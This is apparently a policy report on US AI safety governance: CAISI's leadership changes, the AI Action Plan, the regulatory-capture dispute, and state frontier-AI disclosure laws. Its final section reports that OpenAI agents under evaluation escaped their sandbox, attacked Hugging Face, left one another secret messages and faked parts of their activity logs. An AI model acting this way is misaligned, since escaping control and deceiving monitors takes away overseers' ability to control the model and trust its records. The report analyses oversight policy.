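In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns as the center's director and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July.

A department official said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became CAISI's acting director as well. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

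Burns's removal could also make hiring harder. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the handful of companies that build them. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the government struggles to recruit these experts because they can earn more in the private sector. Disqualifying candidates for past work at Anthropic would shrink the pool further.

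CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Meanwhile, the number of developers with agreements grew from two to five, and the centre also began evaluating Chinese models. The Associated Press reported that Britain's institute has about eight times as much money. Kratsios agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources, and Obernolte estimated it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

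In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its NIST page lists the same six tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes the phrase "demonstrable risks".

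A more important change may be under way in who directs the staff. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a wire story about a report in the technology publication The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

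In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters say that an office closer to the President might get more attention and money. Both could be right, because a warning would reach people with power sooner, but the public might find it harder to learn about it.

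### The consortium

The institute also had the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations helped NIST develop ways to measure AI. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and said it would focus on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". NIST now seeks "technically capable organizations" rather than those "interested in AI safety", as in its original call.

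Much of the safety work remains, although FedScoop described the new direction as part of a "trend away from safety". The consortium's six task groups include one on assessing AI's risks and impacts and another on leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models. NIST is also restarting the old group on chemical and biological security.

NIST's July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* say the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, so the consortium had evidently been mostly idle. Members may describe their participation only in a fixed paragraph that NIST wrote, and must send NIST any opinion article for clearance before publication.

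### A new name or an abandoned mandate?

One view is that Lutnick changed the institute's name in June 2025 but not its work. The testing record supports this. The centre has access to models from more developers than the institute had, may test them without their safeguards, and still covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The administration has also signed three more agreements to examine American models, so it is unlikely that it wanted to stop examining them.

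Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a real change of priorities, from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Some go further and argue that Lutnick ended the government's only general mandate on AI safety. The priorities list CAISI presented in March 2026 gives this view some support. It consists of spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Of these, only secure deployment comes close to covering possible harm to the public from American models.

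Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had said its purpose was to reduce the risks of models, and she counted watermarks that help people tell real content from synthetic as part of that work. The new center's mandate focuses on national security and leaves little room for such work. Lutnick's statement did not assign it to another agency.

The old mandate was weaker than its defenders sometimes imply, because Congress had never written it into law. Lutnick could replace it with a press release, and a later Secretary could restore it just as easily. In June 2025, the government kept its ability to test frontier models but lost its standing instruction to look for dangers beyond the ones it can already demonstrate. Since then, the public has also seen less of what the testers find in American models.

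## What is the case for AI dominance, and how does it treat developers' warnings?

Lutnick's complaint about standards that limit innovators echoed an argument Vice President JD Vance had made to foreign leaders almost four months earlier. Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to an earlier conference on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made a similar argument. The White House turned the argument into a programme on 23 July 2025, when it published the AI Action Plan Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14179.

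The case for AI dominance rests on four premises: AI will determine economic and military power, China is close behind the United States, regulation slows the leading country more than it protects the public, and early rules entrench the companies that ask for them.

### Why the administration wants to win a race

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, data centres, applications and users as well as models, so a country could have the largest one without always having the best model. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) lists a January 2026 report in which the President's economic advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and foresaw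 a possible "Great Divergence" in growth between nations. Small differences in growth matter if they last. After 25 years, an economy that grows by 4% a year will be 62% larger than one that started at the same size and grew by 2% a year.

On China, Vance said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance. The Plan says that America leads in models, computing hardware and data-centre construction, but that its energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The administration also expects foreign adversaries to have the dangerous capabilities of today's American models "in the near future". Vance did not estimate how many months ahead America is, although the harm from any delay depends on the size of that lead.

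Vance compared AI to the steam engine and warned that a new industrial revolution would not come if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. As an example, he said that the European Union's data-protection law makes small firms pay for lawyers or risk massive fines, and that some block European users instead. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation". The precautionary principle requires developers to deal with possible harms before they proceed.

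Sacks made the point about China more directly in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks said a regulatory agency would be like the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that China would not adopt the same constraints.

How much a rule slows a country depends on the kind of rule. Suppose every new American model had to wait 30 days for a government test while its developer kept working on the next one. Each release would come 30 days later, but the country's lead would shrink by only 30 days in total, however many models were tested. If the queue grew longer each year, as Sacks fears, the loss would grow too. If developers had to stop training during the test, they would lose another 30 days with each model.

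Biden's reporting duty did not require developers to wait for approval. The Plan's objection is that the duty "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is a prediction about later rules rather than a burden of the reporting itself.

The premise about incumbents concerns fixed costs. A rule that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue from a company that earns $50 million and 0.1% from one that earns $5 billion. Vance therefore advised governments to consider, when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, whether it would benefit the people or the incumbent.

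The premises are stronger together. If China were ten years behind, the United States could accept rules that slowed development, and if AI gave no lasting advantage, losing the lead would matter less. Defenders of dominance can add that officials could tighten weak rules later, whereas a country that lost a decisive lead might never regain it. But some safety failures are irreversible too. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and nobody can undo an epidemic. Defenders therefore have to show that losing the lead is more likely or more harmful than an irreversible safety failure.

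### The three pillars of the Action Plan

The Plan has three pillars. The innovation pillar directs agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, discourages federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and promotes the use of AI in government, science and industry. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid and more chip factories. Under the diplomacy and security pillar, the government is to sell American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international bodies and enforce chip export controls more strictly.

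Two passages in the innovation pillar affect how officials can respond to a warning. One calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past orders so that the government can drop or change those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission kept its power over deceptive companies after Biden's order was revoked, but this review discourages it from using that power against AI developers. The other encourages open-weight models and leaves whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies.

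*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. They found that agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

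### What the Plan does about safety

The Plan's safety measures are spread across all three pillars and deal with two problems. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm, for example by asking it for help with a pathogen. The other is misalignment, where the model itself pursues something its developer did not intend. None of the four main measures places a duty on AI developers.

| Measure | Who has to act | Carried out by late 2026 | Problem it covers |
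|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models for national-security risks | CAISI and other agencies, with developers' cooperation | CAISI has agreements with five developers and has run dozens of evaluations | Mainly misuse |
| Research on interpretability and control | Research agencies | The Wilson Center's account mentions no new programme | Both |
| Biosecurity | Institutions with federal research money, and the firms that sell them DNA | An older screening framework still applies, but the Wilson Center found no new enforcement | Mainly misuse |
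| Incident response | Federal agencies | NIST has published practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Both |

The administration has done the most on testing. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. The authorities did not say which models they had tested. The Wilson Center could not tell from public sources whether agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure.

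The Plan lists cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as the risks to test for. It also directs CAISI to look for back doors and "other malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI could count an American model that deceives its testers as a security vulnerability, but the Plan does not direct it to look for such deception.

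The Plan's research programme comes closer to addressing misalignment. It funds work on interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings, and on control, in which they look for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it tries to. The administration concedes in the Plan that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes its behaviour hard to predict. Safety researchers share this worry, but the Plan's stated reason for funding the work is to let the armed forces use AI where lives are at stake. A method that exposed a model's hidden aims would be useful for both safety and military use.

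The Plan assigns the programme to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The Wilson Center's account does not mention the programme, but this is weak evidence that it never started, because the account does not cover every recommendation.

The Plan uses firmer language on biosecurity. It would require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. Someone who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still needs the DNA, so a supplier can stop a plot even if the model's safeguards failed. Screening might also catch an order placed by an AI agent acting without instructions.

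The Plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation, and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. By August 2026, the Wilson Center had found neither, though it says some work may be secret. Until the government replaces the 2024 framework, the system relies on suppliers to attest to their own screening.

The incident-response measures cover AI systems that "fail", whatever the reason, so they apply to misalignment too. Agencies are to add AI to their emergency playbooks, and NIST and CAISI are to work with industry on standards for response teams. But a response team can act only after someone reports a failure, and the Plan does not require developers to report them.

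Several people who worry about AI risk nevertheless liked these sections. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the measures on testing, interpretability and incident response. He liked the incident response measures because preparation makes the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the stronger safety testing but also asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

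Bullock wrote that the government should have the personnel, expertise and authorities to guard against national-security risks. The Plan includes measures to recruit researchers and build expertise, but its safety sections give the government no new authority over developers. He also warned that the Plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out, and the mixed record on biosecurity supports his warning.

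Groups outside the industry were more critical. More than 100 civil society groups and academic institutions signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" centred on public well-being and shared prosperity, according to the Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*.

### How the argument reads a developer's warning

A developer's warning often combines a factual claim with a policy proposal. For example, a company might report that its new model can break into well-defended networks, and add that the government should require tests of such models. Under the dominance argument, officials have good reason to take the claim seriously but distrust the proposal.

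In the Plan, the administration treats the dangers of American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Officials can therefore use a developer's warning to decide which defences to strengthen, and perhaps which capability their own agencies should acquire first. On this view, they have little reason to delay the model, because China would develop the same capability anyway.

This reasoning is sound if China would develop the same capability independently at about the same time, but weaker if Chinese developers would get it by stealing the American model's weights or downloading them after an open release. In that case, delay, or at least better security before release, would also slow China down.

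Vance's question about incumbents is a fair one to ask about the proposal, but the answer does not settle whether the warning is true. A company that would profit from regulation can still be right about its model, and CAISI's testers can check whether the model breaks into a test network.

Misalignment is harder to check from outside. The evidence may be a few odd episodes in a developer's training records, which a tester with access only to the finished model would not see. Officials then have to decide how far to trust the company, so general suspicion of its motives does the most damage to the warnings that are hardest to verify.

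The administration has preferred to improve its own ability to assess models rather than regulate developers. In March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Takeaways From The White House's Framework For Artificial Intelligence*, it called for defence and intelligence agencies to consult the developers of frontier models and build the technical capacity to assess those models. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), when Trump set up voluntary pre-release testing in June 2026, his order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

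### The accusation of regulatory capture

Suspicion of developers' motives became a public accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wrote that people could learn to live with it only if they acknowledged that it was real and mastered their fears. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes the passage and reports that Clark also wanted AI companies to be transparent about what they build.

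Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that smaller rivals could not easily meet.

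Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic's chief executive answered on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that the company had praised the Action Plan and had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. He said Anthropic had always preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

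Anthropic had therefore supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Examining a rule's effects is more useful here than guessing at motives, which cannot settle the dispute. The exemption answers much of the charge about startups, because exempt companies have no compliance costs. Among companies that must comply, larger ones still have some advantage. A rule that cost $5 million a year would take about 1% of revenue from a company just above the threshold, but 0.07% from Anthropic, whose annualised revenue Amodei put at $7 billion. SB 53 may cost much less than that, since it mainly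 requires companies to publish documents.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post and, according to the Associated Press, joined Trump's technology advisory council. The investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his accusation of regulatory capture and said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

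The charge is harder to answer for open-weight models than for startups. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, so a rule requiring either would burden open releases most and help companies that sell closed models, as Anthropic does. Amodei replied that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. The Wilson Center describes Anthropic as an ardent opponent of open-source AI. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the text of a specific rule, and Amodei said that everything depends on what a regulation contains.

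Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public hostility that has added to opposition to new data centres. Anthropic needs data centres too, so if Baker is right, the warnings hurt the company. That makes them look less like advertising with no downside, although Anthropic might accept the harm for a larger advantage over its rivals.

Vance's question applies equally to companies that ask for fewer rules. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes praise from the chip designer Arm and the Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large American companies. They also have interests, but that does not make their praise wrong.

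### Do safety rules slow a country down?

Kahn argues that Sacks offers a false choice between regulation and growth. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. He accepts that large chains find compliance easier, but argues that the public is better off with food-safety rules than without them. He adds that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material.

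The restaurant comparison is weak, because no foreign restaurant can gain a permanent lead over San Francisco's restaurants. The nuclear comparison is closer, since it involves military competition with a rival power. But the government was the main buyer of nuclear weapons and controlled their production, while private companies build frontier models and depend on sales to pay for the next ones.

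The Plan itself identifies slow adoption, rather than a lack of good models, as the bottleneck to realising AI's potential. The causes it lists include complex regulation, but also distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. On this account, a hospital may wait to buy an AI system because nobody has shown that it is safe. A rule that produced trustworthy test results would speed up that purchase even if it delayed the model's release by a few weeks.

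Sacks could reply that voluntary standards would provide the same reassurance without an agency or a queue. This may be true for customers who can insist on seeing test results before they buy, but that reassurance does not help people who never chose to use a model and would suffer from a cyberattack or epidemic it made possible.

Kahn also disputes Sacks's claim about China, which has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These laws do constrain Chinese developers. But they don't refute Sacks, because he said only that China would not adopt the same constraints, and labelling laws do not restrict dangerous models.

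### The same premise, opposite policies

The belief that AI decides military power can support openness, but it can just as easily give a government reason to keep its best models from foreigners and hide what its testers find. Yet the Plan encourages companies to publish model weights, which anyone in China can then download, and to sell American AI abroad.

The Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. If the largest ecosystem wins, a country gains by spreading its technology. This reasoning holds for an ordinary model, but not for one that a rival could use as a weapon.

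In June 2026 the administration faced that problem with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and temporarily restricted foreign access to it. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, write that the Plan's emphasis on security now seems prescient, but that the White House has departed from it in practice and increased market uncertainty. Alondra Nelson, quoted by Hendrix and Lennett, describes Trump's policy as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", because it works through trade restrictions and industrial policy.

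Secrecy also affects how the public learns about warnings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials increasingly treat model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Officials can justifiably keep the details of a working cyberattack secret, but they have much less reason to hide that they tested a model and found it dangerous.

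Some Republicans share the administration's view of the AI race but oppose policies it has justified by that race. In July 2025 the Senate, including nearly every Republican, voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote showed that these senators did not accept the race as a reason to stop states from acting, though it did not show that they wanted federal safety rules.

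Amodei also cites the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who he says agree with him that filling Chinese data centres with American chips would only help the Chinese Communist Party win. He considers such sales a greater threat to American leadership than a state law that applies only to the largest companies. His argument is reasonable if computing power decides the race, because advanced chips strengthen China directly, while a disclosure law takes up some of an American developer's staff time.

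### What allies lose

In Paris, Vance invited other governments to follow the American model and said the United States wanted to partner with all of them, but "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign rules on American technology companies. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) interprets the speech as placing innovation above both regulation and international accords. Under Biden, allies had begun to work with Washington on shared safety rules, but Vance was offering to supply them with American AI instead.

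A supplier can also cut off its customers. According to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises, the temporary restriction on Fable 5 helped prompt the British government to study what Britain would lose without American frontier models. The government fears that even short delays in access could hurt productivity and leave British companies more exposed to cyberattacks. Britain says it is reducing its dependence with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, which works against the US policy's aim of having the world run on American technology.

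The administration can reply that cooperation has continued in other forms. In June 2026, thirty-five countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains and infrastructure. CAISI and its British counterpart have also published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

Exports have moved more slowly. The Wilson Center reports that the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its programme to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, but by late August 2026 had not publicly named any it would support.

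## Which disclosure duties did the states create after the federal one ended?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, about three months after the US Senate struck the ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. SB 53, the country's first law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Biden's order had required developers to report privately to the Commerce Department. The three state laws require them to publish documents about their models' risks and to report some matters confidentially to state officials.

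Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year and to maintain a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 left out both requirements. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch".

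### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its first training run. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model.

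Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties. Most of the law applies only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Even if its model were very dangerous, a new company with billions from investors but revenue below that threshold would therefore be exempt from most of the law.

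The main duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
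- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's definition includes loss of control, which Lutnick left out of his instructions to CAISI. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the definition omits other harms, such as disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The state does not choose the thresholds or safeguards, so a company could satisfy the law with a weak framework if the framework covered every topic and the company followed it.

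Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

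A company doesn't have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts these events as incidents:

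- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and the result is death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

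Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

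Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply to large developers alone and can reach $1 million per violation. In October 2025, Amodei reported annualised revenue of $7 billion for Anthropic, or about $1 million every 75 minutes. A fine of that size would hardly deter the company, though it might want to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's assessment of the law (Ziosi et al., 2026), defends this design as a way to collect evidence. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and officials are supposed to verify the companies' claims. But SB 53 gives officials few means of doing so. Cal OES receives summaries, and the law does not entitle it to test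 a model or inspect a laboratory.

### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final version defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. This change brought the law closer to California's.

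New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California gave Cal OES hardly any authority to do this, so New York may find it easier to add detail to its duties without a new statute.

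A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for private companies, ownership. Developers also share the cost of running the system, which gives the office funding that does not depend on the annual budget.

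Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws but has stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports.

The Illinois law's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The other two laws let a company describe its own compliance without any outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the law, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework and still have no reason to call the model safe. The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers amended the bill after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency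 agency raised concerns. The amendments clarified who may conduct the audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information.

| | Former federal duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
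| **What the public sees** | Ordinarily nothing | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same documents and some audit results |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| **Compulsory outside audit** | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
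| **Enforcement** | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general and the new financial-services office | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| **In force** | October 2023 to January 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois penalties and deadlines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

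All three states allow compliance with federal rules to satisfy some of their own requirements. For incident reports, Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as California's, even if the state never receives the reports. In Illinois the same can apply to risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws without such a standard, and a bill in Congress would absorb them into a federal standard.

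### California's two bills on auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that could supply some of the missing verification. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, and buyers and officials have little basis for judging whether an audit was careful or merely flattering.

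The bills regulate the people who check models. GovBuddy's *SB 813*, which reproduces the bill's text, shows that it adds a new chapter to the Government Code, whereas SB 53's duties on developers are in the Business and Professions Code. SB 53 still requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. California would have to change the law again to require audits as Illinois does, but it would then have auditors ready to do them.

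### Following one warning through the three states

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that the model may give enough help with biological weapons to cross the threshold in the developer's own framework.

In California the finding is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. It may not appear in the quarterly summary either, because that summary covers risks from the company's internal use of the model, and the danger here is that outsiders will use the model to make a weapon. A finding that the model tended to get around oversight when the company's own engineers used it would have belonged in the summary. Unless an employee goes to the attorney general, the state might first learn of the weapon finding when the company publishes its system card, possibly on the day of release.

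SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a company's framework legally binding. Once the card is public, the attorney general can compare the release with the framework. If the company released the model without the safeguards it had promised for such models, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million.

However, the company may weaken the promise first. It has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so on a literal reading it could change the framework, release the model the next day, and publish and explain the change four weeks later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain red lines.

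New York's financial-services department would already have the company's disclosure statement, which identifies the developer but is not a permit application. The department would get an incident report within 72 hours if someone were harmed. In Illinois, an auditor could first check in 2028 whether the company had handled the finding as its framework required, probably many months after the release.

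SB 53 gives no official the power to delay, restrict or withdraw the model. Law firms' published accounts of the other two laws describe filings, reports, audits and fines, but no such power. A state attorney general could still ask a judge for an injunction under older laws against unfair business practices or public nuisances, and SB 53 expressly preserves existing remedies. But before anyone had been hurt, it would be difficult to persuade the judge that the release was unlawful if the company had published the risk and followed its own framework.

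### What the old federal duty would have caught

Under Biden's order, the same developer would have had to give the Commerce Department its test results whether or not it planned a release, and Commerce could have asked further questions. Cal OES has no comparable power to question every developer, although the attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation. The federal duty was better for warning the government while a model was still in the laboratory.

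Commerce could also send a report to experts who could use it, such as the testers at the AI Safety Institute or biological-weapons specialists in other departments. California may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but the list of reports its officials may forward does not include the summaries on internal use. Cal OES must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

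The state laws do better than Biden's order once a model is released. The public never saw a report under the order, which also didn't require a developer that reported a danger to have a plan for dealing with it. Under California's law, anyone can read both the plan and the test results, including federal officials, customers and rival companies. The states also protect employees who raise concerns, which matters most when a company has tested too little or described its tests too favorably.

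### The attack that did not have to be reported

SB 53's first serious test was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI evaluation. At a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

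The clause on deception is less clear. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED says this expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer's monitors. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report this if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Cal OES did not adopt this reading, and told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

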